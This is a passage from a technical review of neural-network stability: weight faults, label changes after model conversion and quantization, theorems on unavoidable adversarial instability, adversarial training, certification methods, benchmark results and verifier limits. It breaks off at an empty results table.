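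Accidental faults occur without regard to their effect. Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, simulated them by disturbing the weights of YOLOP, a network that finds objects, the drivable area and lane lines in camera images. Most of the tests added random noise to weights in one of five spatial patterns, from a single weight to whole rows and scattered clusters. Munir ran 385 of the 204,000 possible configurations for each pattern, a sample large enough to estimate a failure rate to within about 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

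Faults that affected a whole row or a scattered cluster of weights did much more damage than faults in single weights. Lane lines were the most sensitive output, while the network's confidence in its detections was less affected. The faults mostly distorted the shape and position of the road markings and drivable area, and rarely made detections vanish suddenly. This could make the faults hard to notice, because a car's software would still receive a plausible list of objects even though its lane lines had moved.

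Real faults may also look different from a single flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated defects in GPU circuits for more than three million simulator hours. Some defects produced infinities, zeros or results that were not valid numbers. When defects flipped bits, they usually flipped more than one. These errors were in calculations, not stored weights, but they suggest that testing one flipped bit at a time covers only part of the problem.

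Such tests are also slow. *TreeFI* (2026) reports that a standard statistical method needed 310,446 bit flips and about 101 hours to assess six layers of DeiT-Tiny, a small image network. A method that used the weights' values to choose its samples needed 48,465 flips and about 16 hours.

Fault injection estimates how likely a wrong output is after a memory fault. It does not measure how often these faults occur in vehicles, which depends on the hardware, its age, temperature and exposure to radiation. Engineers need both numbers to calculate how often a fault would cause a dangerous error. They should not use the high damage from deliberately chosen bit flips in place of either number, because a random fault is unlikely to hit one of the few weights that matter most.

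Monitoring can catch some of these failures. A network that labels almost every image wrongly will fail a test on a few stored images with known labels, and software can stop if a score becomes infinite. A checksum, a short number computed from all the stored bits, can reveal a flipped bit even when its effect on the labels is too small to notice. But a checksum does not help when engineers change the weights deliberately.

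### Conversion and the 37 percent

Developers often train a network in one framework and convert it for another that runs on a phone or in a vehicle. *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2022) compared the labels that four image networks gave to 5,500 images before and after such conversions. Converting ResNet101 from PyTorch to TFLite, a framework for mobile devices, changed 37 percent of the labels. The conversion went through two intermediate formats. Adjusting the compiler's optimization level changed no labels, even at a level that let the compiler break the usual rules for rounding.

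*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) reports a very different result with newer software. Rane converted four image networks and one text classifier, keeping the weights and calculations in full 32-bit precision. None of the 34 conversions changed any labels on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

Rounding errors near a decision boundary are therefore unlikely to explain a change of 37 percent. More likely, some operation was defined differently in different formats, a conversion error that a developer can find and fix. The result is a good reason to test converted networks, but it is weak evidence that ResNet101 was unstable.

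### Compression that keeps the accuracy and changes the answers

Rounding the weights to eight bits leaves at most 256 possible values. If the largest weight in a layer is 1 and the values are evenly spaced, neighboring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.004. In a linear classifier like the earlier example, the margin of 3 would fall by at most 2, even if every rounding error lowered it. Independent errors would typically shift it by about 0.04. Eight-bit rounding should therefore change labels mainly where the margin is already small.

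Rane tested this with the standard eight-bit settings of the same conversion tools. Most of these settings also round the signals that pass between layers. The table gives six of the image results.

| Network | Conversion software | Labels changed | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
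| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

The first four versions would pass a test that allows accuracy to fall by one point. In the first version, the conversion changed about 320 labels. It corrected 102 errors, introduced 114, and replaced one wrong label with another in the remaining cases. In a typical case, the original ResNet-50 gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12. After LiteRT's conversion, the model gave "golden retriever" 0.12 and "cocker spaniel" 0.16.

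Small margins predicted label flips well for ResNet-50 and DeiT tiny. With LiteRT, 84 percent of DeiT's flips occurred in the tenth of the images with the smallest margins. Margins predicted flips less well for MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0, because the conversion damaged these models so much that confident labels flipped too.

Eight-bit conversion can produce different networks from the same settings, because the range of values it covers is set from a sample of images. When Rane repeated ONNX Runtime's conversion of ResNet-50 with a different random sample of 256 images, the two versions disagreed on 3.44 percent of the test images, almost as many as each version and the original network disagreed on. Testing one converted network therefore gives only weak evidence about the labels another will assign.

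In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiseleva (2026) studied how rounding the weights moves the decision boundary. The boundary between two classes moves by approximately the change in the gap between their scores, divided by how steeply that gap changes with the image. The shift is therefore largest where the scores change slowly. An input keeps its label if its margin is more than twice the largest change in any score. The same condition applies to rounding errors during a calculation.

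In Kiseleva's tests with CIFAR-10, rounding the weights to six bits lowered accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3 percent of the predicted labels. Among images with small margins, it changed 24.5 percent. In a smaller network for classifying digits, rounding to eight bits visibly moved the boundary on a two-dimensional slice through the space of possible images, but it changed no predicted labels in the test set because no test image lay in the strip that the boundary had crossed.

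The number of bits a network needs depends on how much it amplifies errors. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) measures this by changing images in chosen ways and comparing the relative change in the scores with the relative change in the image. AlexNet amplified the relative change by a factor of 102 on average and 651 at most. From these factors, the paper estimates that the inputs need 8 bits for an average image and 11 for the worst. The same amplification also applies to rounding errors that arise in one layer and pass through the next.

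*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested whether these flips could come from nondeterminism, since large models can give different answers after a restart. The eight-bit version of one model made 51 decisions differently from the unrounded model. Restarting the unrounded model changed no decisions, and restarting the eight-bit version changed only 5, so most of the difference came from the weights and the lower precision rather than from variation between runs.

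Language models show the same pattern. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reviews earlier work in which compressed models kept their accuracy even though many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Rounding the weights to four bits did the most harm to answers in which the original model had low confidence.

Pruning changes a weight by its whole value, so its first-order effect is the weight times its derivative. Removing small weights should therefore do little harm unless their derivatives are large. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, tested this in small networks that had only 1 percent of the possible connections in most layers before pruning. Removing the smallest remaining weights first had little effect on accuracy until about 80 percent were gone. Removing the largest first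 reduced accuracy to its minimum after only a few percent were gone. They did not report how many individual labels changed, so some may have changed even when accuracy barely did.

The difficulty of the task also affects how much compression a network can tolerate. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to distinguish two kinds of image, then replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Networks trained on similar-looking pairs, such as 7s and 9s, then did no better than guessing, while those trained on very different pairs remained quite accurate. Adding random noise to the weights also reduced accuracy more on the harder task. Networks probably separate similar classes by smaller margins, so the same shift in the scores changes more of the predicted labels.

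A developer can look for these flips without labeling any new data. Before conversion, Rane picked the 200 images with the smallest margins from a pool of 2,000 and recorded the original network's labels for them. LiteRT's eight-bit ResNet-50 changed 51 of those labels, compared with 10 of 200 for randomly chosen images. All 40 converted image networks that changed at least 0.5 percent of the test labels also changed at least one of the 200 low-margin labels. The exact 32-bit conversions changed none. The check cannot show whether the new labels are better or worse, because it compares them only with the original network's labels.

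## Whether training can produce a stable classifier

Ordinary training produces networks that can misclassify an input after a small, deliberately chosen change to it. Researchers have since trained much more stable networks. Mathematicians have also proved theorems that seem to rule out a stable classifier, but the theorems' assumptions mostly don't hold for real images and real training.

### A limit for every possible classifier

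Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit that applies to any way of sorting images into classes, with or without a neural network. They consider all possible images of n by n pixels with h color channels, each a list of n²h brightness values. They weight every image equally, and nearly all of the images look like television static. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images. At most one class can be larger than that.

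The theorem states that, for any c > 0, fewer than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the images in an interesting class keep their label under every change to at most

c√h·n + 2

values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Setting the fraction to 1 percent gives a limit of 633 values, so an adversary could relabel more than 99 percent of the images in any interesting class by altering 0.4 percent of the values. A related theorem uses Euclidean length and gives a limit of about 6.3 for the same images at eight bits per value. That is as long as a change of four brightness levels to every value. When size means the largest change to any pixel, the argument gives no useful limit, because it lets each altered value go all the way from black to white.

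The proof treats two images as neighbors if they differ in one value. Adding every image within about n steps of any sizable set makes the set much larger. If many images in an interesting class were farther than that from the edge of the class, expanding the set of those images this way would produce more images than the class contains. Almost every image in the class must therefore lie near its edge.

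The argument is weakest in its premise that all images count equally. Photographs are such a tiny part of all possible images that a classifier could be stable at every photograph anyone will ever take and still satisfy the theorem, because all of its instability could occur at images of static. The image collections that Yang and colleagues measured are consistent with such a classifier, since training images with different labels lie well apart.

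Dai and Gifford point out that their limit also applies to a person who labels images on a screen. Drawing a few lines in the shape of a parachute changes few pixel values but adds a parachute to the picture, so the person's label should change. Despite this limit, people recognize the altered photographs that fool networks, so the limit allows classifiers to be more stable than ordinary networks are. How much more stable is uncertain, because nobody can search a person's visual system for harmful changes the way an adversary searches a network.

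### Tasks that a network of fixed size cannot solve stably

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, make a claim about trained networks specifically. They fix the number of layers and the number of units in each, then consider tasks with two classes. They prove that for some tasks and some distributions of data, given enough examples, all of the following hold with high probability:

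- Some network of the chosen size minimizes the training loss and labels every training and validation example correctly.
- Every network of that size, however anyone trains it, gives a wrong output very close to at least q of the examples. The harmful change alters at most two inputs, can be smaller than any limit chosen in advance, and is the same for all q examples.
- A network of another size labels every example correctly and keeps those labels within some distance of each example.

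One explanation for the instability is that the network relies on a signal that predicts the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. For example, suppose the label depends only on the first input, whose range is divided into 1,000 thin stripes that alternate between two classes. The second input is 0 for one class and 0.000001 for the other. The network uses ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero and leave positive sums unchanged. With 50 such units in one hidden layer, the network's score has at most 51 straight pieces as the first input varies. Its label can therefore change at most 51 times, too few to match the stripes. The network can still label every example correctly by using the second input, but then changing that input by a millionth flips the label. A network with 1,000 units could match the stripes and ignore the second input.

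Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that more data will not cure this instability and may worsen it. They also conclude that training on harmful changes will not help, because any network of the chosen size that becomes more stable must become less accurate. Both conclusions follow for the tasks in the theorem. Whether they apply to photographs depends on how much data counts as enough. The theorem requires the number of training and validation examples to be at least

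C · max{p⁻³, q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^(3/2)},

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers, p is the allowed probability of failure and C is a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give. With one hidden layer of 100 units, q = 1 and p = 0.1, the requirement is about 1,000·C examples. With ten such layers it is about 10³⁰·C. Unless C is extraordinarily small, the theorem does not reach deep networks trained on any real collection of images. An engineer who gets more data can also choose a larger network, whereas the theorem fixes the network before the data arrive.

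The stable network in the theorem may not be very stable either. The theorem guarantees its stability only within a distance of (C·m/p)⁻⁴ from each input, where m is the larger of the numbers of training and validation examples. For m = 10,000 and p = 0.1, this distance is 10⁻²⁰ divided by C⁴, while a change of one brightness level in an ordinary image is about 0.004.

A second theorem in the same paper shows that for some training problems, a network with nearly the lowest possible loss exists, but no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can find it with probability above one half. Like the first, this theorem shows that hard problems exist but not how common they are.

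### Two networks with no errors

In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) attribute instability to the training loss rather than the network's size. For their main theorem, they construct data that a stable network and an unstable network of the same size both classify without error.

In the four-input version of the construction, class 1 consists of the 16 points at which every input is 0.5 or −0.5. Class 0 consists of points at distance 1 from the origin with at least one input above 0.6 or below −0.6. Half of the examples come from each class. Network f outputs 1 if every input is between −0.5 and 0.5, inclusive. Network g does the same with limits of −0.55 and 0.55.

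| Input | Label from f | Label from g |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a class 1 example | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0), a class 0 example | 0 | 0 |
| (0.501, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a slightly altered class 1 example | 0 | 1 |

Both networks, f and g, label every possible example correctly. For class 1 examples, g's label stays the same under any change with a Euclidean length below 0.05, while an arbitrarily small change can flip f's label. Half of the examples belong to class 1, so f is unstable on about half of the data. By the theorem, at least (½ − q)M of M examples are unstable with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−2q²M). With 10,000 examples and q = 0.02, at least 4,800 are unstable with a probability of 99.97 percent.

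Random changes flip these labels too. A small random change leaves the label from f unchanged only if it moves all four inputs toward zero, which happens one time in 16. With n inputs, the chance of a flip is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The networks that Sutton and colleagues tested, by contrast, tolerated heavy random noise but failed under tiny chosen changes. The theorem therefore describes a different kind of instability from the one researchers usually find in trained networks.

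The theorem also states that the weights of the two networks can be arbitrarily close. In the example, f and g have identical weights and differ only in the constants that set their limits, 0.5 and 0.55. Multiplying all weights and constants by a small number κ leaves both boundaries in place but shrinks the difference between the constants to 0.05κ. The closeness therefore comes partly from scaling, since the constants still differ by 10 percent.

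A loss computed from the final labels is zero for both networks, so minimizing it does not favor g over f. This argument also assumes that the class 1 examples lie exactly on the boundary of f and that the loss depends only on the output of a hard threshold, 0 or 1. Classifiers normally train with cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct class. In f, every class 1 example has a tied score, so its probability is 50 percent and its loss is 0.69. Adding a small constant to the class 1 score would lower the average loss and push the boundary away from those examples. Ordinary training would therefore tend to move the network away from f. The theorem shows only that f exists, not that training tends to find it.

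Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues suggest that training on perturbed copies of each example could remove this instability, although checking every point around an example is impractical when there are many inputs. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić reject this remedy. The papers are compatible because a stable network of the chosen size exists in the first paper's construction but not in the second's.

The last part of the 2023 theorem depends less on special geometry. A network can be stable at every example engineers test and unstable at one they encounter later. If such an example turns up once in 100,000 draws, a test set of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

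### Training on worst-case changes

The most common method for making networks more stable is adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and later researchers strengthened. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its objective as a minimum over a maximum. In the notation used here, training looks for

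the weights θ that minimize the average over examples (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y, θ), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

L is the loss and y is the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on x itself, while adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of x. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so the procedure approximates it. For each image, Bartoldson and colleagues proceed as follows:

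1. Start from a random change of at most 8/255 per pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than 8/255 from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run ten times, then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

The linear example with 1,000 inputs shows why adversarial training changes what a network learns. That image counts as correct in ordinary training but as an error in adversarial training, because changing each input by 0.04 flips its label. Correcting the error requires a larger margin relative to the sum of the absolute weights, which favors a few strong signals over many faint ones that nearly cancel.

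Many recent networks use a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus β times a penalty for the difference between the outputs on the unaltered and altered images. Engineers use β to balance accuracy and stability. Neither TRADES nor standard adversarial training provides a proof of stability, because the search during training may miss the worst change.

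### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing provides a certificate, meaning a provable guarantee. The method adds random noise to an image many times, labels each noisy copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist deliberate changes to their inputs, cites 2019 work on the method by Cohen and colleagues as an example of a defense with such guarantees.

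Suppose that the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the network gives the most common label to a fraction p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

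The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary at distance r from the image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a noisy copy across it, and this component has standard deviation σ. A noisy copy therefore stays on the correct side with probability Φ(r/σ), and solving Φ(r/σ) = p for r gives the formula. For the same p, a boundary of any other shape requires a change at least as large to alter the vote.

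If σ = 0.25 and 99 percent of the noisy copies get the same label, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this covers any change of up to about 2.7/255 per value. A change of 8/255 to every value, the usual limit, has a length of 1.74, which is outside the certified radius. For the vote to resist chosen changes of length up to 0.58, the network has to tolerate random noise with a typical length of 13.9, about 24 times as long.

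Smoothing therefore works only with a network that already classifies very noisy images well, which usually means training it on noisy images. It would not fix f in the earlier example, because f gives most noisy copies of a class 1 example the label 0. The vote is also slow, because the program has to estimate p by classifying many noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the sample shows with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. Adding more noise raises this limit but obscures more of the image.

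### Limiting how steeply the scores change

The bound from the first section, m/(2L), can also provide a certificate. Here L is a Lipschitz constant, the most that any score can change per unit of perturbation. A designer can build a network with a known, small L and train it to produce large margins m. Computing the certificate then takes a single run of the network, with no noise or search.

Multiplying the layers' limits gives an upper limit on L. If one layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, L is at most 6, and a margin of 3 certifies a radius of 0.25. Dividing the first layer's weights by 3 and the second layer's by 2 lowers the limit to 1. But if the added constants shrink to match, the margin falls to 0.5 and the certified radius is still 0.25. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues use the same rescaling to show that a small Lipschitz constant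 does not make a network stable. Training therefore has to keep each layer's limit fixed while it raises the margin.

The certificate may also be much smaller than the true robustness radius, because the product assumes that every layer stretches the same difference as far as it can. Restricting every layer avoids products as large as AlexNet's 790,000, but it also restricts what the network can compute, which can reduce its accuracy.

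### How stable the best networks are

Researchers compare networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under every small change tried in a standard search. The figures below come from AutoAttack, a set of four automatic searches. These searches can miss changes that cause a wrong label, so the true figures may be lower.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) lists the most robust network on each RobustBench track, and all of them use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues used a different architecture to reach similar robust accuracy with fewer errors on unaltered images.

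| Images | Limit on the change | Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | Wu and colleagues | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | MeanSparse | 75.1% | 44.8% |
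| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web and reached a higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0 percent. The newest network that Bunzel found on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind what is now possible.

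These are large gains, since deliberately chosen changes can make an ordinary network mislabel nearly every input it had labeled correctly. They also show that the inevitability theorems are far from ordinary practice. But the best networks still mislabel a quarter of the small CIFAR-10 pictures after changes that a person would usually struggle to see.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the attack changes what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network, which had a robust accuracy of 73.7 percent, misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the altered images. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of them no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another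 animal. The assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows therefore fails for about 7 percent of the test set when the attack targets a robust network.

Removing those 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5 percent. The researchers also estimate that people would label about 90 percent of all the altered images correctly, assuming they made no mistakes on the images the network got right. This estimate is rough, and it doesn't measure human robustness, because the search was for changes that fool the network, not the three people.

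### What stability costs

Bunzel compared the accuracy of 186 robust networks on unaltered images with that of ordinary networks. The robust networks were less accurate than ordinary networks with the same architecture, where that comparison was possible, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. With the Euclidean limit on CIFAR-10, the gap was 4.0 points. These averages include older networks, and the gap has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the mean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 62.6 percent in 2019 to 77.4 percent in 2024, while the accuracy of the best ordinary network rose from 87.5 to 91.0 percent.

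A shortage of training images explains part of this loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a generator. With only real images, accuracy was 77.2 percent and robust accuracy, measured with a weaker search than AutoAttack, was 56.9 percent. When nine in ten images were generated, the figures rose to 94.4 and 73.8 percent. Gains in both would not be expected if accuracy and stability were simply in conflict. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports gains in both, from having the classifier learn from an image generator's internal features.

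The conflict between stability and accuracy is easier to see when the data and architecture are fixed. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the number of search steps in the final stage of training on ImageNet. Going from one step to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6 to 52.5 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0 to 73.0 percent. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a stable network cannot rely on faint patterns that would help it label ordinary images. More data probably helps because the network can learn better patterns to use instead.

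Adversarial training also takes much more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, ten search steps per image multiply the computation in each training step by about nine. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. They predict from hundreds of smaller training runs that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent and that reaching their estimate of human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The prediction extrapolates to about a billion times the computation of their largest run and assumes a single family of architectures, so it is weak evidence for the exact figure and better evidence that enlarging the same networks gives diminishing returns.

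Wang, Li and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training first on small images with a weak search, then briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. In one comparison, shrinking the images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by 75 percent and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points.

### How far the gains carry over

Training a network against changes limited by one measure of size often makes it more stable under changes limited by other measures. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their largest network only against changes with a limit on the largest pixel change. On ImageNet, it still beat the best earlier networks trained in the same way by about 14 points under a limit on Euclidean length and by about 13 under a limit on the sum of all pixel changes. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, likewise found that small improvements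 in architecture and training helped even more against kinds of change that the network had not trained on. However, these limits all apply to pixel-by-pixel changes, and no such limit closely describes the effect of a shifted camera or a patch of fog.

Even a one-pixel shift can change an image by more than the limits used in adversarial training, so the training objective doesn't cover it. Bunzel warns that results on corrupted images may differ from those under AutoAttack. Engineers worried about compression, camera differences or movement have to test for them separately.

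Robust networks also don't necessarily divide images into classes as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used agreed with the people on 49 to 51 percent of the pictures made to produce a disagreement between it and another network. The average had to be close to 50 percent, because each person's choice matched exactly one network's label. A more informative result is that 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 percent of the time.

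A classifier that is stable under small changes to its inputs may still be unstable under small changes to its weights. In a linear classifier, the worst-case weight change of a given size shifts the score by an amount that depends only on the input, not on the trained weights, so adversarial training protects against weight changes only if it widens the margin. A network that will run on noisy hardware therefore also needs a method aimed at the weights, such as training with weight noise.

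## How stability is measured and where the measurements fail

The robust accuracies in the previous section came from searching for harmful changes, which is only one way to measure stability. Other measures can give very different results for the same network. The table applies four of them to the linear classifier from earlier, with 1,000 inputs of 0.5, weights of ±0.1 and a margin of 3.

| Measure | Result |
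|---|---|
| Test accuracy | The label "car" is correct |
| 10,000 random changes of 0.04 per input | No flips |
| A search for a harmful change of up to 0.04 per input | The label flips |
| The largest possible certificate | No change below 0.03 per input flips the label |

Test accuracy is measured only on unaltered inputs, so it gives no information about nearby inputs. The other measures cover altered inputs, but they differ in which changes they include and in how much a good result proves.

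### What a clean noise test proves

The simplest test adds random noise in many independent trials and counts how often the label flips. Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 trials and sees no flips. If the true flip probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. The engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is at most about 0.0003. For n trials without a flip, the 95 percent upper limit on p is about 3/n.

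A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the frames are independent and resemble the trials, an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the flip probability still allows about 32 flips an hour. Lowering the limit to one flip an hour would take 324,000 trials without a flip, and lowering it to one flip in 1,000 hours would take 324 million.

The trials have to sample scenes as well as noise. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 noisy copies of each of 100 photographs, they provide little evidence about other photographs. Suppose 2 percent of scenes lie so close to a decision boundary that noise often flips their labels. A random sample of 100 photographs has a 13 percent chance of containing none of these scenes. Consecutive frames from one video are even less informative, because they show nearly the same scene.

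Even a perfect result on random noise gives no information about deliberately chosen changes. In the linear classifier, a chosen change can flip the label even when no realistic number of random changes of the same size would do so. Randomized smoothing can turn noise tests into a certificate only because the certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the network's own label.

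In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) find an upper limit on a network's error under random noise instead of counting flips. They add noise to the inputs, compute the average squared error over the test set, and repeat this many times. Their measure is the smallest value that the error does not exceed in at least 95 percent of the repetitions. For classifiers they use the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer. With two classes, it equals (1 − q)² for a single input, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct class.

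This measure is easy to compute and needs no access to the weights, but it does not reliably track label flips. In the toy classifier, the change that lowers the probability of "car" from 52.5 to 49.9 percent flips the label but raises the Brier score only from 0.226 to 0.251. A change that lowers the probability from 99 to 60 percent does not change the label but raises the score from 0.0001 to 0.16. Averaging over the test set also hides which inputs are unstable.

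### Defenses that only looked robust

Finding a harmful change proves that the network is unstable at that input, because anyone can run the network on the altered input and check. But a search can miss harmful changes that exist, so robust accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on the true value.

A common way to search for label-flipping changes is to follow the gradient of the training loss. This search fails when all the toy classifier's weights are multiplied by 10,000. The scores become 21,000 and 20,000, the probability of "car" rounds to exactly 1, and the loss and its gradient are then exactly zero. The search has no direction to move in, even though a change of 0.05 to each input still flips the label.

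A search for small changes that alter a classifier's output can fail because the network's gradients are a poor guide to those changes, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Rounding the pixels before the first layer has a similar effect, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. Random steps inside a network can also interfere with the search, because the gradient then varies from run to run.

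Many early defenses seemed to work because of such effects. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses without certificates from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven obscured the gradient. The researchers adapted their search to each defense, for example by replacing a rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random runs. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

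Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that results would depend less on the tester's skill. Its four searches have fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. One search uses a loss that does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant, which avoids the problem in the example above. Another uses no gradients and instead tries random changes to square patches of the image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks. In all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

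AutoAttack is now the standard test on RobustBench, but it is a fixed set of four searches. A new defense could obscure the gradient in a way that defeats all of them, so a careful evaluation also includes a search designed for that defense.

An annual contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute properties of networks, provides recent evidence of how much searches can miss. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of 60 tasks, some of which have built-in harmful changes designed to be hard for standard gradient searches to find. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found harmful changes in 45 tasks. PyRAT, which came third overall, found them in 7, and two other programs that attempted the tasks found none. These tasks are artificial, so the figures do not measure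 how often searches fail on ordinary networks.

### How a verifier proves a certificate

A verifier cannot try every altered input, so it takes the range allowed for each input value and computes a range for every unit in the first layer, then the next, until it has a lower limit on the margin. If that limit is above zero, no allowed change to the input can alter the predicted label.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a margin m:

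h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − 4h₂ − 1.1

Both inputs equal 1, and each may change by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| h₁ | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| m | 1.8 − 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.1 | 2.2 − 0 − 1.1 = 1.1 |

The lower limit on m is negative, so the proof fails even though no allowed change flips the label. h₁ is lowest when both inputs are 0.9, while h₂ is highest when x₁ is 1.1 and x₂ is 0.9. These cannot happen together because x₁ would need to have two different values, but a method that stores only a range for each unit cannot account for this.

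Better verifiers track how each unit depends on the inputs. Here, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and in that range h₂ is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Replacing h₂ with this line gives m ≥ −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5. The right-hand side is at least −1.1 + 2.7 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the margin stays positive and the proof succeeds.

In larger networks, these straight-line limits are also often too loose. The verifier can then split the problem into cases. In the example, it could treat x₁ ≤ x₂, where h₂ is zero, separately from x₁ ≥ x₂, where h₂ equals x₁ − x₂. The network is linear within each case, so the limits are exact. But a network with k units that might be on or off can require up to 2ᵏ cases, so a proof can take too long. Albarghouthi distinguishes complete methods, which can always prove or disprove a property given enough time, from approximate ones, which may fail to prove a true property because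 their ranges are too loose. The best programs in VNN-COMP 2026 combined straight-line limits with splitting and ran on GPUs.

### What current verifiers can handle

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five sets of tasks in the 2026 competition.

| Network and images | Weights | Allowed change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
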